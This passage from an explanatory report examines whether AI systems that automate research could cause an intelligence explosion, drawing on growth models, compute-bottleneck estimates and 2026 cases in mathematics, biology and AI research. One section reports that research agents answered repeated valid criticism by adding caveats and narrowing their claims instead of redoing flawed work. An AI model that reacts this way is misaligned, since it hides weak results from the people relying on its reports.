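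In Tadepalli's model, growth therefore keeps accelerating only if machines become more efficient at the tasks they can do and also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. The returns on efficiency and on taking over tasks must both exceed 1. The first is the *r* of 1.07, and the second is 3.45.

Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs to test how much this result depends on uncertain data. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the runs. In another 37 percent, machines took over tasks fast enough but did not become efficient enough. The 49 percent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and on the model being right, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

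The most useful finding is that the outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an intelligence explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Laboratories could measure this rate on their own models far better than outsiders can infer it from public prices.

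Software quality, *A*, is hard to measure, which is a problem for all these estimates. Researchers can measure how much less computing power a new model needs to match an old one. But some improvements let a model do things that no earlier model could do with any practical amount of computing power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* acknowledges that nobody knows how to weigh such an improvement against a gain in efficiency. If new abilities help research more than the efficiency figures suggest, the estimates of *r* are too low. If laboratories have gained these abilities mainly by training larger models, the abilities are little evidence of what better software could achieve alone.

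### The growth of machine research effort

The self-reinforcing loop in these models involves only software, but companies also buy more computers each year. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of machine and human research effort from all sources. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, a summary of their argument, reports that the number of AI models people can run is growing 25-fold a year. That is about 500 times as fast as the growth in the number of human researchers, which is about 4 percent a year.

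The ratio is so large partly because it compares yearly percentage increases, 2,400 percent for machines against 4 percent for human researchers. Human researchers take almost 18 years to double in number, while the machines take about 2.6 months. Measured by doubling time, the machines still grow about 80 times as fast.

With growth this fast, the change could come suddenly. Suppose machines now do a thousandth as much research as people. After a year of 25-fold growth they would do 2.5 percent as much, and perhaps few people outside the laboratories would notice. After two years they would do more than 60 percent as much, and after three years almost 16 times as much.

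MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid technological progress, such as a century's worth in a decade, once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They argue that this does not require a software feedback loop and would happen even if computing power stopped growing in the near term and algorithms improved more slowly.

Jones's equation allows a rough check of this claim. A century of progress here means what human researchers would achieve in 100 years if their number kept growing by 4 percent a year. With λ at 0.6, achieving that in ten years would take about 480 times today's human research effort throughout the decade. With no duplication (λ = 1), it would take about 126 times. The value of β doesn't affect these figures, because the machines would have to solve the same problems that people would have solved over the century.

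If machine effort had just matched human effort and kept growing 25-fold a year, it would reach 480 times the human level in about two years. At fourfold growth a year, it would take about four and a half years. The claim is therefore reasonable if machines can replace researchers and the number of machines keeps rising for a few years after they match human effort. It is much weaker if growth stops soon after that, because matching human effort produces only the temporary 1.52-fold rise.

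The comparison also counts the gains machines get from better computers and software, but leaves out how these improvements help human researchers. A biologist, for example, can do more with a faster computer and an AI assistant. But to close the gap, such help would have to raise each researcher's output about 24-fold every year.

The assumption that more copies of a model produce proportionally more research is more doubtful. The 25-fold figure measures how many copies people can run, and most of those copies cannot yet do a researcher's whole job.

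## 2017 to 2026: what stays scarce when machines supply the inventors

Machines that can do only part of a researcher's job leave the rest to people. Even machines that could do the whole job would need computers, laboratories and factories. Good's argument assumes that design is what limits progress, so neither constraint matters much. Since 2017, economists have tried to work out how far machine inventors could speed up progress if something other than inventors stayed scarce.

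### When part of the work becomes instant

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and machines learn to do 80 days' worth of the work instantly. The other 20 days' work still takes 20 days, so the project goes five times as fast. If a share *s* of the work becomes instant, the whole speeds up by a factor of at most:

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Greatest possible speed-up |
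|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors would speed up most programs less than people hoped.

Speeding up the machines helps less and less while humans still do part of the work. If machines did 80 percent of a 100-day project ten times as fast, the project would take 28 days. Making them infinitely fast would save only eight more days, while giving them half of the remaining human work, also at ten times the speed, would save nine.

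A team gets the full benefit of automating a task only if the people who did it can move to the work that remains. Suppose a laboratory has 80 people who write code and 20 who run experiments, and machines take over the coding. If all the coders can learn to run experiments, the laboratory can do five times as much research. If none of them can, the 20 experimenters continue at their old pace, and better coding machines add little.

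The rule also assumes that the laboratory keeps doing the same kind of research. Once coding costs almost nothing, the laboratory might choose projects that need more code and fewer experiments. The economic work is mainly about how far such a switch can go.

### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built on the economist William Baumol's observation that when an industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and its share of the economy often shrinks, as farming's has. Industries that improve slowly then take a growing share of spending, so overall growth depends increasingly on them. Computers became more than 100 billion times as fast between 1943 and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate.

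How much a slow task holds back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one task or input can replace another. At zero, producers need the two in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. Below 1, each is essential, and an unlimited supply of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Economists call such tasks "weak links" because the scarcest one holds back total output. Above 1, producers can manage without one if they have enough of the other.

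Aghion and colleagues applied this idea to research. With σ below 1, their model gives three results:

- **A single burst of automation** speeds up progress for a while, but growth then returns to its old rate.
- **Steady automation** keeps growth higher. If machines take over 5 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. After about 14 years, each remaining task has twice as many people working on it.
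- **Complete automation** can make growth explode, provided that ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. In their model this is the same condition as a returns parameter *r* above 1.

If σ equals 1, growth can explode while people still do some of the work. In one example, machines do half the tasks in both production and research, and growth becomes infinite if new ideas raise output strongly enough. Aghion and colleagues thought a σ below 1 was more natural. If σ were above 1, building more machines would be enough to cause explosive growth under fairly general conditions, even without AI.

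They also considered a machine that improves its own intelligence without limit. If physical work is essential, the machine's effect on the economy depends on whether it can keep making that work more productive. The laws of nature might prevent this. A power station, for example, can turn only part of its heat into electricity, however clever its designer. The intelligence explosion Good described could therefore happen without a similarly rapid increase in what people can build or buy.

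Faster invention could also make human research unprofitable. Suppose machines do the first step of every invention but people have to do the second. If each new product replaces the last almost immediately, companies have too little time to earn back what they paid the researchers. They may then stop paying for the human step, which would slow progress.

### A slow explosion

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a paper still marked as preliminary, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how strong these effects are. They estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. On this account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines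 they had, the sector would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

These figures depend on ChatGPT, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If automation has gone half as fast as its estimates imply, the estimated lead of machines over people falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1.

They also calculated what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks make up a share *s* of total costs, output rises by a factor of:

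(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this equals 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 percent. If cognitive work makes up a third, automating all of it would raise output by half. With their preferred σ of 0.3, the gain is less than a fifth. The formula leaves out any gain from displaced office workers moving into the remaining jobs.

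Over a longer period, machines can also take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti summarise this feedback in a number, Φ (phi), which compares the growth in income per person with the growth in total output that pays for research and new machines. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. From figures for the start of their simulations, they approximate it as:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement in human work + yearly fall in the share of human tasks ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ yearly growth in output

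If automation continues as it has in private business, this gives (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 1. Their exact value is 0.95, so growth speeds up but doesn't explode. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, the result is (0.5 + 4 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 2, and growth explodes.

Even the explosion takes decades. In the computer-industry case, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. In the private-business case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been with steady growth. Both results assume that the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero. If people must always do 3 percent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the private-business case, this difference does not show for about 75 years,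 so forecasters could not tell from early growth figures which path the economy was on.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much sooner and so forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links.

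But the speed of automation matters at least as much as the weak links. Even the faster simulation starts with machines taking over only 4 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, a rate that would halve them in about 17 years. A general-purpose AI that could learn most office work in a few years would break with that history. However, Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people still decide which hypothesis a computer should test. If such decisions are the last to be automated, research could stay dependent on people long after machines do most of the work.

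### Computing power for experiments

An AI laboratory has fewer physical tasks than the economy as a whole, so machines may be able to take over all its researchers' work. They will still need computing power, because testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it and comparing the result with an older one. Tadepalli leaves this limit on computing power out of the model in which machines must take over human research tasks quickly enough.

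Suppose computing power stays fixed while machine labour grows, and labour and computing power start with equal weights. If σ is 0.5, research input is:

2 ÷ (1 ÷ labour + 1 ÷ computing power)

Labour and computing power both start at 1, so research input also starts at 1. If computing power stays fixed, nine times the labour raises research input to 1.8, and 99 times the labour raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited labour would only double it. The laboratory would get no more research input than if machines had doubled its labour by exactly matching its human researchers and its computing power had also doubled.

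The limit changes greatly as σ approaches 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | Unlimited |

The exact elasticity makes little difference over the first tenfold increase in labour, but it matters much more once labour has grown a thousandfold. A laboratory's research could therefore accelerate impressively and still be close to its limit.

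Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity, σ, from what AI companies buy. When one input becomes cheaper, a company that wants to keep costs down uses relatively more of it, and the size of the shift shows the elasticity. If the price of computing falls to a tenth of its former level relative to wages and the company uses 100 times as much computing per employee, σ is 2, because 100 is 10². If it uses only about three times as much, σ is about 0.5.

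They collected 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought far more of it per employee. From this they estimated a σ of 2.58, at which machine labour could easily replace computing power.

Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by the number of experiments it could support at the size of the company's leading models, and estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

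The same purchases can support both conclusions. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the price of computing falls to a tenth, each employee uses 100 times as much, and the leading models become 1,000 times as large. Measured in raw computing, σ is 2. But an experiment at the size of the leading models now needs 1,000 times the computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much, and each employee can run only a tenth as many. Measured in these experiments, σ is 0.5, because a 100-fold rise in price has cut use tenfold.

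Which of the two measures is better depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Raw computing power is the better measure if a method that helps a small model reliably helps a large one, but the number of large experiments matters more if some problems appear only at full size. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* leaves this question open and describes the evidence as mixed.

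The data cannot settle the question. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments the same every year, so the second estimate could hardly show companies cutting back as those experiments became more expensive. The first estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated computing prices differently.

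### Getting more from each experiment

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research than in other industries. A well-known estimate for American factories is 0.7, which, if it applied to AI research, would limit research input to about six times its starting level. But most such estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment only about doubled, while an intelligence explosion might multiply machine labour many thousandfold.

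Studies of factories also measure the number of workers but not how clever or fast they are. A better researcher might choose more useful experiments, run them on smaller models and stop failing ones early. A survey of eight AI researchers gives weak evidence of how much this could matter. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

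Better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If an improvement halves the computation needed both to run a machine researcher and to train a model of a given ability, the same computers can support twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments. Research input then doubles, whatever the value of σ. A low σ therefore creates a fixed ceiling only if better software does not reduce the computation needed for the necessary experiments.

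A sceptic can answer that the experiments needed also get larger. A laboratory that uses every gain in efficiency to train a stronger model will need to test its next ideas on a comparably strong one. On Whitfill and Wu's second measure, the gains cancel out because better software improves training and experiments by the same proportion.

Forethought replies that over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power. Fewer experiments were therefore possible at that scale, but progress in algorithms did not slow. This is good evidence that researchers can learn a great deal from smaller experiments. It isn't conclusive, because laboratories were also hiring quickly and using more computing power in total, which could have hidden a growing shortage.

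Forethought's best guess is that the elasticity σ lies between 0.83 and 1. It estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone could achieve within a year what would otherwise take at least 100,000 times as much training compute. That range is wide because there are few direct measurements of σ.

Cunningham and colleagues add that a laboratory needs computing power to run machine researchers and train each new model, as well as to do experiments. They say training also requires suitable data.

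### Chips and medicines

Outside software, testing and production often take much longer than design. A leading chip factory takes roughly three months to turn a blank silicon wafer into finished chips, because the wafer goes through more than a thousand steps. If designers have to study one trial chip before designing the next, they get only about four rounds a year, however fast they think.

New factories take longer still. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. Existing factories can sometimes produce better-designed chips, but a new method of printing chips may need new machines and suppliers as well.

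Medicine offers an even clearer example. In January 2020 the American company Moderna and its government partners designed a COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so a faster designer could have saved at most about two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. Most of that time went on tests and production, including a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. The researchers had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the disease to compare the vaccinated group with the rest.

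Better thinking can still reduce the testing each invention needs. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If machines chose candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines. Accurate simulations could also replace some trial chips. But machines would need data to build accurate simulations, and for poorly understood parts of the body, much of it would have to come from slow experiments.

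These delays do not rule out an intelligence explosion entirely in software, but they limit how quickly it could lead to new medicines or to the additional computers the machines might need.

### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could help produce more AI. Machines could write better AI software, invent better chip technology, or build more chips and the factories that make them.

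| Loop | What limits it | Likely time for one round at first |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Computing power for experiments and training, and the room left for more efficient software | Seconds for a small change to months for a new model |
| Chip design | Trial chips, access to factories, and physical limits on computation | Months for a design that existing factories can make, years for a new production method |
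| The whole production chain | Construction, specialised equipment, materials, energy and physical labour | Years |

A software explosion uses only the first loop. The second type combines software with better chip technology, and the third uses all three loops. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that the broader types could happen even if a software explosion soon stalled or never began. They would start more gradually but could eventually become very fast.

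The software loop could be the fastest because it can run on existing computers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, which came from both better software and more computing power.

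Better chips would remove part of the limit on software. With a σ of 0.5, multiplying machine labour by ten while computing power stays fixed multiplies research input by only 1.8. If computing power also rises tenfold, research input rises tenfold. But the chips have to be made and installed first, so a laboratory that has used up the gains available from software could advance only as fast as its hardware.

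The production loop starts slowest because it has to copy physical things. Suppose machines and robots could run the whole production chain, from mines and power stations to chip factories, and could build a second one in two years. Capacity would then double every two years. Growth would accelerate only if the machines shortened the next doubling, for example by designing factories that robots could assemble faster. Even then, they would have to wait for materials to arrive and equipment to be tested.

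People could keep the slower loops going until robots could do all the physical work. Machines acting as engineers could design chips for human technicians to make, or direct people building a factory. The supply of skilled people, permits, land and electricity would still limit the work.

The three types would also put different people in control. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country by default, because a single laboratory could run it on its own computers. An explosion that used the whole production chain would depend on many industries and countries, each of which could withhold something the others needed.

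## 2025 and 2026: how much of human inventive work machines now do

Economists have modeled what would limit machine inventors once they could do a researcher's whole job. By late 2026, AI systems had shown they could do part of that job. They were very good at solving clearly stated problems, but people still chose most of the problems and could not check the answers as fast as the machines produced them.

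### Erdős's open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Some turned out to be easy once someone tried them, while others became central to whole fields. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists 1,217 of them. In August 2026, 652 were still open, and Bloom chose 68 that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A person's solution to any of the 68 would have been worth publishing in a high-level journal.

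Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five AI models did on the 68 problems. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no human help. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Including failed attempts, Astra's solutions cost about $10,000 each, which is cheap for results of this quality.

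One of the two concerned graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The points of some graphs can be coloured with only two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues had asked about infinite graphs that come close to this, in which any finite piece needs only two colours once a few lines are deleted. They suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however few the deletions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that Astra proved them wrong by showing that three colours are always enough if the number of deletions grows slowly enough with the size of the piece.

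Epoch also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. It disproved a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem". All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved, though some of that money paid for repeat solutions. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems all failed.

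Hall's community of copies would be much less useful if every copy had the same biases. Astra disproved the colouring conjecture six times, and Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. Copies of one model can therefore solve a problem in different ways. They may still share the same blind spots, but the 172 failures are not evidence of this, because those problems may just have been too hard.

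The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability because a model can find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. An earlier OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

Epoch AI's benchmark web page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. The count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but OpenAI supplied many of them in a single release.

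### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model received about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from one AI agent (a program that plans and carries out a task by itself) answering one prompt.

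It is unclear who chose the problems. Some were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), they suggested that the model had posed the problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer when a magazine asked about this. If they are right, the model did more of the inventive work here than Astra did on Bloom's list.

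Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9 percent, but this is not a reliable success rate, because one family can contain several results and OpenAI decided which results were significant enough to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants the company to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on.

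OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day. It also revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and affected two related papers. In late November, Infobae reported that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the rest to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

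Some of the largest claims still await confirmation. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many computing problems. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the findings.

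A mathematician must also confirm that the statement proved in Lean matches the original problem, because Lean guarantees only that the argument proves the statement as written in Lean (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Even then, the Lean proof may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, so the mismatch probably does not invalidate the solution. But mathematicians who study the paper may be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

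OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm must be at certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version, and that three specialists, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to lead the checking. OpenAI withheld another proof, 1,147 pages long, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, so there is little reason to count it as an invention until outsiders can read it.

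Mathematicians also have to understand the proofs to build on them. One professor told a reporter that he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another wrote that a colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. A correct proof that nobody understands settles a question, and machines might be able to use it, but it gives human mathematicians few new methods for the next question.

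### The disputed enzyme system

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI system Claude had led the discovery of an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's biologists had asked Claude to search a huge collection of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes.

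People chose the family of enzymes and ran the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided what was interesting within it. The agents therefore had a larger part in choosing the problem than Astra had with Bloom's list. But nobody yet knows what the system does, or whether it can edit genes. Anthropic had not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal. It acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claimed credit only for finding the pattern and for what the pattern suggested.

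Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same system for four years. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he discovered the enzymes in 2022 and the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. He had not published either discovery, but he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and papers to Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes his concern that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not access them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that Mestre's work had influenced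 the result.

If Mestre's dates are right, people made the discovery first. Claude's part would still be evidence of inventive ability if Claude worked independently, just as Gray's telephone is evidence of his. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first uploaded his drafts. A success would show that a model could make the discovery without Mestre's help, though it would not prove that the September search was independent.

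The number of agents is also a poor guide to how productive each one was. If all 950 worked for the full 21 hours, they worked about 20,000 hours in total, which would take one person ten years of full-time work. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis takes an experienced scientist weeks to months. The agents may have looked at far more sequences than a scientist would, but the comparison is a reason not to count each agent as another researcher.

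### Two research projects in AI

A mathematical conjecture gives a machine a definite target, but in much other research, part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on this kind of research using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One studied the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other developed a way to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives unexpected kinds of data.

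The researchers gave each paper's main question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, without showing it the paper's methods or findings. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

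The agents had tested their hypotheses on small samples of artificial or hand-picked data and abandoned them too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts, often for the same faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

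The study is small, and its graders knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that machines would soon improve themselves into superintelligence. A rejection alone would also be weak evidence, since NeurIPS rejects most papers written by people. The records of the agents' work are better evidence, because they show the agents receiving sound criticism and failing to change course.

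Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The agent found more realistic data but made many of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited. Stronger models than either one tested were available by the autumn, so the result may already be out of date.

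### Which steps machines do

Machines did most of the working out in all four cases, but much less of the choosing and checking.

| Step | Erdős problems | OpenAI manuscripts | Enzyme system | AI research projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Bloom | Unclear, perhaps partly the model | Anthropic's biologists in outline, then the agents | The original authors |
| Having the idea | The model | The model | The agents, unless Mestre's work guided them | The agents, but they gave up their best ideas early |
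| Working it out | The model | The model | The agents | The agents |
| Checking the result | Lean | Lean for about 42 percent of main results, mathematicians for the rest | Anthropic's biologists | The original authors |
| What is still uncertain | How new the ideas are | Whether the remaining proofs are correct | What the system does, and whether the agents found it independently | Whether newer models would do better |

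The missing steps can be a large part of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. If choosing problems and checking results take 40 percent of a mathematician's time, machines that did everything else instantly would make the mathematician at most two and a half times as fast.

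### What a measure of inventive capacity would need

Inventive capacity is a rate, but a benchmark score is the share of a fixed list of problems that a system solves. If two systems each solved 3 percent of Bloom's problems but one cost a hundredth as much, the cheaper one could attempt a hundred times as many problems for the same money. A count of papers comes closer to a rate, but a minor correction adds as much to the count as the solution of a famous problem. The 722 manuscripts also include alternative proofs of the same results.

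A useful measure would have to sample many fields, because skill at proving conjectures is weak evidence of skill at designing medicines. It would also have to cover every step of invention, including the choice of problems, which Bloom's benchmark leaves out by design.

Originality is harder to judge. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but Bloom pointed out that it had only found solutions already in the literature. Choosing problems with no known solution prevents this mistake, but solving one does not show how new the idea is, because a small change to a known method can sometimes solve a famous problem.

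Expert referees can judge qualities such as novelty and clarity better than a computer can. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the First Proof project, in which thirty referees assessed 39 machine-written solutions to ten research problems without knowing their source. The referees considered novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness. For seven of the problems, at least one solution passed. But organisers would have to repeat this work for every new system.

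An invention's value often takes years to become clear, because it depends on what other people do with it. A test of a model's inventions could ask experts for an early estimate of their value and later count how often others used them. By the time the count was available, developers would probably have replaced the model several times.

Cost estimates should include failed attempts, human guidance and human checking. If an expert needs 40 hours to check one manuscript, checking 722 would take about 14 years of full-time work. Lean could do much of that checking, but people would still need time to understand the results. A fair comparison would give machines and human teams the same new problems and the same budget, and report every attempt by both.

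No one has made such a comparison across many fields, but Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives a rough indication of AI use in mathematics. It found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, while 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some mathematicians may not mention the help they get, and the August figure came before OpenAI's large release.

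### One inventor or all of them

Astra has solved some clearly stated problems that had defeated specialists for decades. It failed to solve most of the problems on Bloom's list, but people had not solved those either. On the individual reading, however, Good's definition requires a machine to surpass every person at every intellectual activity, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell short in open-ended research. No comparable test shows that the newer models have overcome this weakness, let alone that they meet the whole definition.

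Machines have come closest to the collective reading in mathematics, because it needs little equipment and a computer can check many of the results. Bloom's list includes only problems that people had failed to solve and leaves out everything they had already done, so its 17 solutions don't show that machines outpace human mathematicians. A fair comparison would need problems that neither people nor machines had attempted.

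In fields that depend on trials and factories, machines are much further from matching people. The enzyme system is one promising lead, but biologists still have to find out what it does. Machines in 2026 make real contributions to invention, but nothing in these cases suggests they equal the combined output of the world's inventors.

More copies would bring machines closer to the collective standard only if the other steps could keep up. If each of OpenAI's 4,000 problems took three hours, 500 copies of the model could attempt them all in a day. To repeat this every day, somebody would have to supply another 4,000 worthwhile problems daily, and mathematicians would have to make sense of hundreds of new manuscripts.

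## 2025 and 2026: whether machine inventions speed up the making of better machines

Machines can do a large share of inventive work without speeding it up much. If engineers spend a tenth of their time writing code, a machine that writes all of it saves them only that tenth. In a self-reinforcing loop, the machines' inventions would have to speed up the making of better machines, and those machines would have to speed up the making of their successors even more. Since 2025, AI companies have published many figures on the share of their research that machines do, but far fewer on how much faster the research goes.

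### AlphaEvolve's savings

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, was among the first AI systems whose inventions helped to make the next generation of AI. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describe how it works:

1. A person describes the problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a separate program that scores solutions.
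2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
5. The system keeps the best programs that work correctly, while preserving some variety so that the search does not settle on one approach too early. It then goes back to step 2.

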